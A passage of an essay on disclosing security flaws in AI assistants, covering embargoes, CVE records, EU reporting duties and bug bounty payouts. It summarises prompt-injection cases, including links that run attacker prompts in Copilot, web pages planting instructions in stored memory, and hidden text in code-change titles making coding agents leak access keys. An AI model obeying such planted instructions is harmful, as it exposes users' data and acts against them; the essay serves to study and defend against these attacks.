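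The Notion AI case also challenges the view that AI flaws are unsuited to embargoes. The error was discrete, and the vendor could repair it overnight by making the software wait for the user's answer. The flaw was ideal for a short embargo, but the embargo failed because the report did not reach the people who could repair it.

### One weakness in several products

The finder's choice is harder when a flaw affects more than one vendor. Assistants are prone to this because they share designs as well as models. PromptArmor found that Notion Mail and Rovo both displayed images from addresses that the assistant had written, a leak that Google had already blocked in Gemini's replies. Varonis writes that it found a link attack called Reprompt in Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026, and that RovoBlast worked similarly. An attentive reader would have learned from a public account of the Copilot attack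 what to try on Rovo, which remained vulnerable until July.

When several vendors share a vulnerability, publishing as soon as the first has a fix exposes the customers of slower ones. Waiting for all of them can delay publication. If five vendors each have an 80% chance of finishing within 90 days, and their work is independent, the chance that all five finish in that time is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A common embargo tends to last as long as the slowest vendor needs, and every extra participant could leak the finding.

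Project Zero's experience supports both worries. The ten cases in which Google extended the deadline include Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers that stayed private for 216 days, and four flaws in Exynos modems, which phone makers build into their own products. Yet Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks, delay patches and include some companies but not others without a consistent rule.

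These cases differ in who can fix the weakness. If several products use one vendor's model and the weakness is in the model, the finder can report it to that vendor, which then has to warn its customers. If each company has made the same mistake in its own software, as with the images, the finder has to test and report each product separately, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to do so.

A single publication date is most useful when the details would transfer easily to other assistants. The general idea behind the image leak was already well known, so hiding it from other vendors would protect nobody. A finder could publish the idea immediately, so that other companies could check their own assistants, and keep the working example for one product private until its vendor had fixed the leak.

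### When several people find the same flaw

AI tools may make it more common for two people to find the same flaw at the same time. Stanley (2026) raised this problem in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted in April to oss-security, a mailing list for open-source software security. He coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, which were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a model had found, and to stop keeping such reports private.

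He also worried about leaks through public AI services. Developers were asking these services to help them repair flaws that were still under embargo. If the operators trained new models on those conversations, details of the flaws might later reach other users.

In a follow-up the next day, Stanley explained that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but that there were so many reports that details were accidentally becoming public too soon. Opening reports immediately would also let more developers help with the repairs.

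His colleagues had sent him three arguments for keeping embargoes. The first was that some business contracts with AI companies promise that information from one customer's conversations will not reach other customers through the model. The second was that new data takes about six months to enter a public model, which is longer than the embargo. The third was that AI services are slow and expensive, so claiming that someone else could use one to find the same flaw amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money.

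The argument from training delay holds for a 90-day embargo, but the delay would not have protected a report that stayed private for eight months, as RovoBlast did. The argument from cost is weaker, because people searching popular software with similar tools are likely to look in similar places. Stanley decided to keep embargoes and to continue reminding colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful with public AI services in the meantime.

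The risk of parallel discovery grows with the length of an embargo. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds the flaw, the chance is about 14% over three months and 34% over eight. If AI tools raised the monthly chance to 20%, those figures would rise to about 49% and 83%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why an embargo that was reasonable when few people were searching may become too long.

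Stanley's reasons apply only partly to assistants. Outsiders can read an open-source project's code and send in a fix, but nobody outside Google can fix Gemini, so making a report public would not bring the same help. A finder's AI tool cannot read Gemini's code either, but it can send an assistant thousands of variations of a known attack, and finders can build on published work about one product when they test the next. Different finders reached the two Rovo findings by different routes, and Atlassian had both reports at once for more than six weeks in 2026.

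The number of reports may prove as serious a problem for vendors as parallel discovery, because a longer queue gives reviewers less time for each one. Notion's case shows what can happen when someone at the first stage wrongly rejects a valid report. A finder who stays silent after such a mistake protects nobody, because the vendor does not know it has anything to fix.

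## What is put on the public record

Publication can mean that the finder writes about the flaw, the vendor issues an advisory, the flaw gets a CVE identifier, or the vendor makes a legally required report to an authority. Each has its own readers, and a flaw can have one without the others, though news coverage often treats them as the same thing.

| Record | Who produces it | Who uses it | What for |
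|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | The finder | Researchers and other vendors | To understand the attack and test similar products |
| Advisory | The vendor | Customers' security staff | To learn whether they were exposed and what to do |
| CVE identifier | An authorised body, often the vendor | Scanners, databases, anyone comparing accounts | To refer to the same flaw |
| Report to an authority | The vendor | Regulators and national response teams | To follow and coordinate the response |

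The finder's write-up is usually the most detailed public account of a vulnerability, and sometimes the only one. Even Google's statement on the Gemini calendar attacks appeared in an appendix to the finders' paper. But a finder cannot tell a company whether anyone used the vulnerability to attack its staff. The vendor can better answer that in an advisory, because it knows when the fix reached everyone and may have logs from before then.

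A CVE identifier only names a flaw. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that an entry doesn't show an organisation which flaw to address first. Identifiers are still useful, because a shared one would show at once whether the Bugcrowd record of RovoBlast (the flaw in Atlassian's assistant Rovo) and Varonis's article describe the same flaw.

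### Why assistants fit the catalogue badly

The CVE catalogue works best for software that people install. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code. The flaw let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, such as a bug report. Its entry, CVE-2024-3303, gives three ranges of affected versions, one of which starts at 17.8 and ends just before 17.8.2. An administrator can check the installed version against those ranges, manually or with a scanner, and then install a newer version.

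Customers of a hosted assistant have no version number to check. They don't choose which version of the server software they use, and during a gradual release two accounts may get different versions on the same day. A scanner on the customer's network cannot inspect the vendor's servers. If the vendor has already fixed the vulnerability when its public entry appears, the customer has nothing to install.

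An assistant's behaviour can also change without a security fix. When a vendor replaces the model but keeps the product name, an attack that used to work may stop working, or one that used to fail may start to work.

Dates can partly replace version numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow dates to be used to identify an affected product. An entry could therefore list an assistant as vulnerable until a certain day in August, and customers could search their logs up to that day. The start of the period is harder to determine, since the vendor may not know which change of model or tool first made the attack possible.

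The program also requires each entry to give a type or cause, preferably from CWE, a public list of software weaknesses. CWE-1427 covers prompts built in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. But according to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, a security centre in Luxembourg, indirect prompt injection may belong under a different weakness, because the root cause may be that the product trusted a source it should not have. Two analysts could reasonably classify the same calendar attack differently, which makes such attacks hard to count.

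Vulnerabilities in installable AI software are easier to put on the public record. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examines 295 GitHub advisories for packages related to language models. Code injection, a long-known weakness, was the most common of the 99 types of weakness in them, and none of the implementation weaknesses was specific to language models.

### What the CVE Program asks of vendors

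The CVE catalogue once excluded hosted services, as Seifried and Chin (2018) discussed in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1*. The current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, forbid anyone who assigns identifiers from basing the decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI. The revision history doesn't list this rule among the latest changes, so it predates August.

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers. There are more than 530 of them (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), and many are vendors that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. An authority should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will become public, and the product is within its scope. It should also make the flaw public if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk.

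In these rules, "should" means a recommendation, and the vendor usually makes the first judgement about its own product. A vendor can therefore follow the rules and still publish nothing about a flaw it considers minor.

When a flaw affects only fully hosted services, its CVE entry must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud decided to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act, and to tag them this way. The policy covers Google Cloud's products, so it does not commit Google to assigning CVE numbers to flaws in the Gemini phone app.

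A vendor gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE identifier but cannot veto one, according to a comment in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024). If the flaw is public and the vendor's numbering authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another authority to assign the identifier. MITRE also accepts requests from finders when a vendor is unwilling or cannot be reached. A missing identifier may therefore mean that the vendor declined to assign one or that nobody requested it.

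The rules are less settled for attacks that get past a defence. The program advises against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Someone who rewords an injection to get past Gemini's classifier would probably not get a new number for that alone. The case for numbering SafeBreach's attack on Gemini's consent check is stronger, because the check appears to have relied on output that the attacker could steer.

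If a fix is incomplete, the authority may give the remaining weakness a new number or keep the old one. Either could apply to ZombieAgent, which got around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak.

The program also recommends treating default settings as vulnerabilities when their effect on security is surprising or poorly documented. This recommendation counts against Google's reply that the default permissions in Vertex AI were "working as intended".

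Guidance specific to AI has been slow to arrive. Minutes from the CVE Program (2024) in August 2024 mention a blog post meant to open a series on which AI flaws were in scope. The following January, the CVE Program (2025) recorded that a survey on when to assign identifiers had produced "surprisingly mixed results", and the CVE Board (2025) heard that a working group was still drafting a position. By October, the CVE Board (2025) was discussing a draft playbook covering prompt injection. The program does not appear to have published it.

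The working group emphasised that most of the problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that an identifier should help users find and repair a particular flaw, and that an entry for a model's susceptibility to hostile prompts would only restate a problem common to all models. NVIDIA would instead assign identifiers to applications that fail to control access to the model or limit its output. It allows a possible exception for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training.

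This division is convenient for NVIDIA, which releases models itself, but it is also practical for assistants. Customers who use Copilot or Rovo often don't know which model is behind them, so they would recognise an entry for the product rather than one for the model.

### Numbered in Copilot, unnumbered in Rovo

Microsoft has assigned CVE numbers to flaws in Copilot. One is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed sensitive data without the victim having to click on anything.

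The other, CoSnitch, became public in August 2026 as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in mid-August. The attack chained three flaws. Copilot ran the attacker's prompt as soon as the user clicked a prepared link. The prompt could then send out data from the conversation and from connected services such as Gmail. Separately, a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's stored memory when the user asked Copilot to summarize the page.

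Microsoft gave CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws, a single CVE number. The CVE Program recommends separate numbers for flaws that a vendor can fix independently, and a single number when the authority assigning them is unsure. According to TechRadar, Microsoft has not explained its fix, so outsiders cannot tell which case applied here. Customers can use the number to refer to CoSnitch, but not to find out how Microsoft dealt with each flaw.

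TechRadar's conclusion that users have nothing to do may be too optimistic. Varonis warned that planted instructions survive changing a password and even re-enrolling a device. Unless Microsoft also cleaned up existing memories, someone attacked before August could still have the attacker's instructions in their account. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the attack, so the risk is probably small, but checking Copilot's saved memories would be a sensible precaution.

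RovoBlast was a similar case with a different public record. Atlassian fixed it on its servers on 8 July 2026, and no identifier had been reported by 8 August. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026), published two days later, mentions none. Varonis published its analysis on 7 August and advised customers to disconnect unused services, keep legal and personnel files out of Rovo's reach, turn off unneeded browsing agents and watch the logs for unusual activity.

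Both attacks began with a link, and both vendors made the fix on their own servers, so the technology doesn't explain why one flaw has an identifier and the other apparently doesn't. Atlassian may have judged the flaw differently, or nobody may have asked for an identifier.

### Three coding agents with no advisory

A version number does not guarantee a public record either. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports on flaws that security researcher Aonan Guan found in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. These developer tools work with code on GitHub, but they have the same weakness as an assistant that reads someone's mail. Guan hid instructions in text the agents read, such as the title of a proposed code change, and the agents revealed access keys.

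All three companies paid him. According to The Next Web, none of them published an advisory or assigned an identifier.

The vendors have said little publicly. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 (critical) and added to the security considerations in its documentation. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid for the report in March. The Next Web gives no explanation from any of the three vendors for the missing advisories, and a later advisory could make its claim outdated.

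Anthropic's change to its documentation is a public record of a kind. It may help someone setting up the tool for the first time, but it does much less for a team that installed an earlier version and has no reason to reread the instructions. Developers often keep a tool at a fixed version so that it behaves predictably, and a scanner could have warned them if the flaw had an identifier. The difficulties of cataloguing flaws in hosted assistants hardly apply to an installed tool.

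GitHub could certainly have assigned an identifier. It is a numbering authority, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had already published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026, which a GitHub employee believed was a one-year record for any authority. Anthropic became an authority only on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), but it could have asked another authority for an identifier before then.

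Anthropic's new status may not change how it handles flaws in its own tools, including Claude. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that find flaws in other organisations' products, and Anthropic's designation may be of that type.

### Whether a vendor may fix a flaw in silence

A vendor that repairs an assistant on its own servers can do so without telling anyone. One argument for not publishing a notice is that customers have nothing to install. Another is that a security team that has to read entries requiring no action may take longer to reach one that does. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a count of 174 new CVE entries a day in 2026, up from 132 in 2025.

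Not publishing a notice may also avoid helping attackers. Most fixes for prompt injection are partial, so a notice that describes the method could help someone find a variation that still works.

The first of these arguments leaves out what a customer might need to do besides installing a patch. A company whose documents may have leaked also has to search its logs, change any passwords the documents contained and perhaps warn its own clients. It is unlikely to start this work without a notice. Mascellino reports that the RovoBlast attack left an audit trail resembling ordinary research, so an administrator would need to know what to look for and which weeks to check.

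Delay makes this search harder. Suppose a company keeps its logs for 90 days and first learned of RovoBlast from Varonis's article on 7 August. Its logs would go back to 9 May, which covers the last 60 days before the fix. Atlassian had known about the flaw for 246 days when it was fixed, so the company could check only about a quarter of that period.

Without publication, other vendors also lose a chance to learn. Varonis's January account of a similar link attack on Copilot gave them such a chance, but publication does not ensure that anyone acts on the lesson. Atlassian already had the RovoBlast report when that account appeared, and still took until July to address it.

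A notice can leave out the attack method and still name the product and interface, the data at risk, the dates of exposure, and the signs to look for in the logs. A busy team can use the tag for hosted services to put those entries in a separate queue.

A vendor that cannot yet publish even this much could publish a hash, or fingerprint, of each finding, as Anthropic (2026) does for flaws it finds in other people's software. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash. If vendors did this for flaws in their own assistants, customers could later establish what a vendor had known and when, although the hash would not help them in the meantime.

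A vendor can most easily justify keeping a flaw private if it found the flaw itself and has complete logs showing that nobody exploited it. If customers' data was exposed for months, secrecy is much harder to justify, because those customers have a risk to assess, and the CVE Program treats that as one of its grounds for publishing.

### Reports to authorities in the European Union

Laws that require reporting set their own conditions for when a report is due, and the reports usually stay confidential. Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, applies from 11 September 2026 to makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. They must report a vulnerability when they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, and they must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products.

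| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The first two deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, which makes it hard to fix a flaw silently once criminals are using it.

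A researcher's private report does not trigger the duty to report if nobody has attacked real users. Based on the facts Varonis gave, CoSnitch would therefore not have required a report, even if Microsoft had fixed it after the start date.

Whether the Act covers a hosted assistant depends on how people reach it. A phone app is a product under the Act. The manufacturer's servers count as part of that product if the app needs them for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the server software or had it designed under its responsibility. This seems to include the servers behind an assistant's phone app. The Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a web page, unless the service supports a product that the Act covers. The same server flaw could therefore be reportable for an assistant with an app but not for one without.

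The EU AI Act bases its incident reporting duties on harm rather than flaws. Serious incidents include death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must generally report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases. The ability to read a calendar does not by itself make a general assistant high-risk. Article 55 separately requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

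These are the terms of both laws as adopted in 2024, and a vendor needs to check the current texts for amendments to the dates and procedures. The laws also have different triggers, and that difference is less likely to change. If criminals stole people's calendars through an assistant's phone app, the Cyber Resilience Act could require a warning within a day, even if nobody suffered further harm. If the assistant gave dangerous medical advice without an attacker, that Act would normally not apply, and a duty under the AI Act would depend on the type of system or model and on how badly someone was hurt.

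## What vendors, researchers and users gain and lose

A private report gives a vendor time to repair an assistant before criminals use the flaw or journalists write about it. Google had defences in place when the Gemini calendar attacks became public, while Notion had to respond to an article about a flaw it had not yet fixed. But a vendor worried about its reputation may also keep quiet about a flaw, because customers won't leave over something they never hear about.

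Reports also take up staff time. In the first year that Google paid for reports of flaws in its generative AI products, it received just over 140, and only about one in six led a product team to make a change. That rate was similar in Google's other programmes, but AI reports could be harder to check. Analysts sometimes couldn't reproduce misbehaviour even with a clear video of it, because closely related models can respond differently and a problem may vanish and return as Google retunes a model.

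A valid report then creates a second problem, since stricter defences make the assistant less useful. Vendors hear far more about the drawbacks of a defence than about its benefits, because users notice blocked requests but not failed attacks. Piao and colleagues quote GitHub's policy, in which the company says it will "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off" for some AI issues. GitHub is open about this trade-off, but its users bear much of the risk.

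A company that classifies a reported flaw as expected behaviour avoids paying for a repair or a reward. The classification is sometimes right, but the company has a financial interest in choosing it. Microsoft created a similar conflict of interest in a bounty it ran in early 2026 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of its assistant. The bounty excluded flaws that Microsoft addressed by updating only the documentation. The exclusion makes sense when a finder has misread a setting. But when a default setting exposes data, the finder could lose the reward because Microsoft chose the cheapest remedy. Paying for any report that leads to a change, including to the documentation, would remove the conflict.

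### What the four vendors pay for

Piao and colleagues found only 33 bounty programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used their ordinary reward scale for these flaws. Four paid less for them than for most other flaws of similar severity, and nine paid more, often because they counted AI products among their core assets. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaw.

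The current rules at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft differ more in what they cover than the top sums suggest.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Top sum | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | Changing a victim's data or account, stealing sensitive data | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other content issues |
| OpenAI's safety programme | Hijacking a victim's agent at least half the time, other harmful actions by agents | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
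| Microsoft's Copilot programme | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | $30,000 | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, content issues |

Google's rewards depend on both the product and the harm. According to SecurityWeek, reporting an attack that changes a victim's data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting data theft earns up to $15,000 for either, and up to $10,000 for products in the lowest tier. Multipliers can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

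OpenAI gives no sums in its announcement. The $7,500 figure comes from a news summary, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which adds that the report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it. OpenAI has offered more for jailbreaks in separate campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get past all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions with one prompt. The two sums are not fully comparable, since the $25,000 was a single prize and many finders can earn the $7,500.

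Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists awards by type of flaw, severity and quality of the report. It pays $30,000 for critical flaws such as code injection. A prompt injection that leaks someone's mail would more likely count as information disclosure, worth up to $12,000, or inference manipulation, worth up to $8,000. A poor report of a critical information disclosure flaw earns $4,000, a third of the award for a good report. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) extended rewards to moderate flaws, which now earn up to $5,000.

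Microsoft may refuse to pay for any category of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This exclusion could cover a lot, because every large vendor is working on broad mitigations for prompt injection. A finder cannot know in advance which categories Microsoft will exclude. Microsoft also refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, although someone testing Copilot from outside can rarely tell whether a flaw is in the model or in the software around it.

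The Copilot programme covers personal accounts. The bounty for the business version ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only participants in a live hacking event could earn its rewards. Microsoft may still pay for other reports under its standard award policy, but finders have less idea what to expect.

Anthropic has a public bounty for vulnerabilities in code and infrastructure and a separate programme for universal jailbreaks. A prompt injection that makes Claude act against its user does not fit clearly into either.

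These sums are much smaller than the top rewards for conventional flaws. Microsoft pays up to $250,000 in its programmes for software on computers and local servers. HotHardware's *Google Raises Top Android Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million* describes a reward 50 times Google's maximum for an AI flaw. To earn it, a finder must take and keep control of a security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the user. That may take an expert team months, while someone can write a malicious calendar invitation in an afternoon. A vendor that bases rewards on the effort of finding flaws will pay little for prompt injection, even when the victim loses as much as from a conventional flaw.

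### What finders receive

Actual payments tend to be well below the maximum. Atlassian's programme paid $6,000 for RovoBlast, which could expose a company's documents with one click. For the three coding agents that leaked access keys, Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. The Next Web lists Google's payment as undisclosed, but it was reportedly $1,337.

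Anthropic's $100 reward is hard to reconcile with its own assessment of the flaw. Anthropic asked the finder whether the attack could steal more sensitive data, confirmed that it could, and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Under its own reward scale, Microsoft would pay at least $4,000 for a critical disclosure in Copilot. The products differ and Anthropic doesn't have to match Microsoft's rewards, but the gap shows that a reward's size is a poor guide to a flaw's severity.

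Google paid a little over $50,000 in its first year of AI rewards, or about $360 per report received. If all the money went to reports that led to changes, the average reward for those was about $2,100. If each report took 40 hours, a researcher whose reports all led to changes would earn about $54 an hour, while one with the average success rate would earn about $9. Total AI rewards had passed $430,000 by October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is still small compared with the $17.1 million Google paid to more than 700 researchers in 2025 alone, a figure reported in 24tv.ua's *Пользователи сами виноваты*.

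Public credit can be worth more than a bounty to someone looking for a job or clients. Microsoft may publicly acknowledge finders whose reports lead to a fix but do not qualify for payment. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports that arrive on or after 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty programme. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and finders can stay anonymous. If Google applied the same threshold to AI flaws, most reports would remain unpublished, judging by the average payment in the first year.

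Finders must also give up some freedom to publish. Google says "we buy bugs, not silence", and it does not try to control what finders write, but it pays a reward only if the finder gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing. If a vendor is slow, a finder may therefore have to choose between warning users and being paid.

The second researcher to report a vulnerability usually earns nothing. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, so a researcher who spends weeks confirming an attack runs a growing risk that someone else will report it first. This encourages researchers to report quickly, even though reports need care because an assistant's behaviour is uncertain.

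### Legal risk and account bans

Testing an assistant can look exactly like attacking it. A finder who sends a malicious invitation to their own second account may break the vendor's terms, and the vendor may close both accounts. If one is the finder's everyday Google account, they could lose years of mail.

In 2024, Longpre and others proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. They mainly argue that outsiders cannot check a vendor's claims if the vendor can punish them for trying. Because the most important tests look most like misuse, researchers may also avoid them or keep quiet about the results. A vendor can instead invite researchers to run tests, but then the vendor chooses who evaluates it.

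Policies have moved some way towards the first promise. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the rest. They also found that 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws commit to response times, compared with 31% of the others. These figures do not establish that vendors treat finders better once they address AI.

Large vendors with legal departments and established bounty programmes are more likely both to offer a safe harbour and to mention AI. Suppose that 80% of these large vendors and 10% of the others offer one, whether or not they mention AI. If large vendors made up 81% of the vendors that mention AI and 11% of those that don't, 67% of the first group and 18% of the second would offer a safe harbour. These are the same shares as in the study, even though mentioning AI has no effect in this example. The real proportions are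 unknown, but Piao and colleagues found that model providers, which mention AI most often, also had the most complete policies.

Policies that give only a contact address explain only a little of the difference. If all 21 were among the 120 policies that do not mention AI, and none offered a safe harbour, excluding them would raise the share of those policies with a safe harbour from 18% to about 22%. A better test would compare each vendor's terms before and after it first mentioned AI. Piao and colleagues collected archived policies that could support this comparison, but used them to trace changes in AI-related terms.

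A clause may also not protect a finder who tests something out of scope, even if the test reveals serious harm. Nor can the vendor grant protection on behalf of other companies. OpenAI requires tests involving MCP, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, to comply with the terms of the companies that run those tools. The other legal terms are not much help either. In policies that do not mention AI, about three-quarters of the compliance clauses name no specific law and contain only a general request to obey applicable laws.

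Vendors have done less about account bans. Microsoft, which also offers a legal safe harbour for its bounties, asks finders to create test accounts and put "MSOBB" in the account name where possible, to mark them as security research accounts. This could help its staff tell a tester from a criminal, but Microsoft doesn't promise to leave the account open. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Researchers can cite it, but if they have to do so after losing an account, it protects them much less than permission in advance would.

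One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Someone caught stealing a stranger's calendar data could say they were about to report the vulnerability, and a user seeking instructions for making a weapon could say they were testing the assistant.

A vendor can mostly prevent criminals from using a safe harbour as a defence by limiting it to people who attack only their own accounts, stop when they see anyone else's data, and report promptly. A thief who took a stranger's calendar would have broken those conditions and would not be protected. Criminals also gain little from a safe harbour, since they generally rely on not being caught.

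The second case is harder because even a test confined to the researcher's own account can reveal dangerous information, and nobody can take that knowledge back. It seems reasonable for a vendor to approve these researchers beforehand, as OpenAI did when it took applications for its biological safety campaign. Requiring approval would be excessive for most tests of whether an email can make an assistant delete a meeting.

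### Publicity for security companies

A security company can profit from disclosing a flaw even if the vendor pays nothing. Varonis, Radware, SafeBreach and PromptArmor all sell products or services related to the risks they publicise, and a memorable name such as ZombieAgent or RovoBlast makes the story easier for news outlets to repeat. Sales income lets these companies fund work that a bounty of a few thousand dollars would not cover. SafeBreach, for example, returned to Gemini after Google's first fix, and the public learned more about that fix from SafeBreach's work than from Google's statement.

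The same interest gives companies reason to describe a flaw's worst consequence first and leave the conditions for later. SafeBreach's live video attack is alarming, but a real attacker would also have needed a suitable website. Jungco's article on the research carried a headline about millions of Android users who could have been exposed, although no evidence had emerged that anyone had used the technique. The flaw is still real, but these details matter to someone deciding whether to disconnect a feature immediately or wait for a fix.

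Suppose an attack works only if the victim uses a certain phone, has connected a certain app and asks a certain kind of question. If 30% of users meet each condition, independently of the others, about 2.7% of users are exposed. A company could truthfully call the flaw critical for those users, but readers might think it is critical for everyone.

Vendors have the opposite bias, as Google showed when it called the Gemini scenarios theoretical. Readers can allow for both biases by checking how many attempts were made, what settings were used and whether a third party repeated the attack. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, which makes Radware's account easier to trust but does not establish how often the attack succeeds.

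Academic researchers also have a stake. Piao and colleagues observe that academia and industry both benefit from a cycle of proposing defences, breaking them and proposing new ones. They quote the late security researcher Ross Anderson's description of how the software industry used to work, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three", and expect customers to end up buying extra filters for products that vendors did not design to be secure.

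### What users know

The vendor and the finder agree on an embargo without asking the people whose data is at risk. In the Android notification attacks, SafeBreach and Google knew for 290 days that a message could make Gemini open the windows in a user's home. Users generally did not know this, even though the attacks still worked for part of that time.

Secrecy may well have protected those users, but they could not judge whether it did. The vendor might have had logs, and the finder knew which features were dangerous, but a victim might have seen only a normal-looking reply.

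Fixes also burden users with extra confirmations and refused requests, often without telling them which attack made these necessary. A business customer can ask for incident notices in its contract and can usually switch off connected apps for everyone, but someone using a free assistant has no contract to negotiate. A vendor that does not publish an advisory avoids embarrassment, but it leaves users unaware that they should check their calendars or delete a false entry from the assistant's memory.

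### Whether larger bounties would make assistants safer

Piao and colleagues cite earlier research that found bounties increase the number of reported flaws, often at a lower cost than the vendor's own security work. A larger bounty should also persuade some skilled people to test Gemini or Copilot instead of a product that would otherwise pay more.

Researchers look for the kinds of flaws that bounty rules reward. Bounties favour attacks, such as calendar leaks and unwanted tool calls, that one person can demonstrate on their own account, with a clear victim and a result that analysts can repeat. Attacks that work only occasionally do not meet OpenAI's threshold. Bounties are also likely to miss slow harms, such as users approving requests out of habit, because no single report contains the flaw. They rarely cover harmful content. Only 5% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied accept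 reports of discrimination, toxicity or misinformation, although these are common among public incidents. Paying more for accepted flaws would draw even more attention away from the others.

In 2024, Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other problems outside its bounty program. A grant pays for the work whether or not it finds a flaw, so it suits questions such as how often people notice a suspicious action when an assistant reads it aloud. But the vendor still chooses which researchers to fund.

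Larger rewards also attract people who submit whatever an AI tool produces. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a widely used program for transferring data, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of the reports curl received had once described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% while the number of reports doubled, so the total number of real vulnerabilities reported also fell. He ended curl's bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive for poorly researched reports.

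The database company Turso also ended its bounty. It estimated that a bad report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to answer (IT Brew, *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*). On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because a surge of mostly invalid, AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* adds that Google promised an update by the first quarter of 2027. It also says that Intel suspended its bounty, but Intel has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason.

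These programmes mostly concern code, and Google's AI bounty remains open. Assistants may be even more exposed to the problem. An analyst can often dismiss a false claim about code by reading the lines in question. But an AI tool can take seconds to invent a claim that an assistant occasionally misbehaves, and an analyst may need hundreds of clean test runs to dismiss it.

A bigger reward can leave a vendor with fewer useful reports. Suppose a team receives 100 reports a month, ten of them valid, and has just enough time to check them all. It then raises its rewards and receives 20 valid reports and 480 invalid ones a month. If the team can't tell them apart in advance, it will check about four valid reports a month, down from ten.

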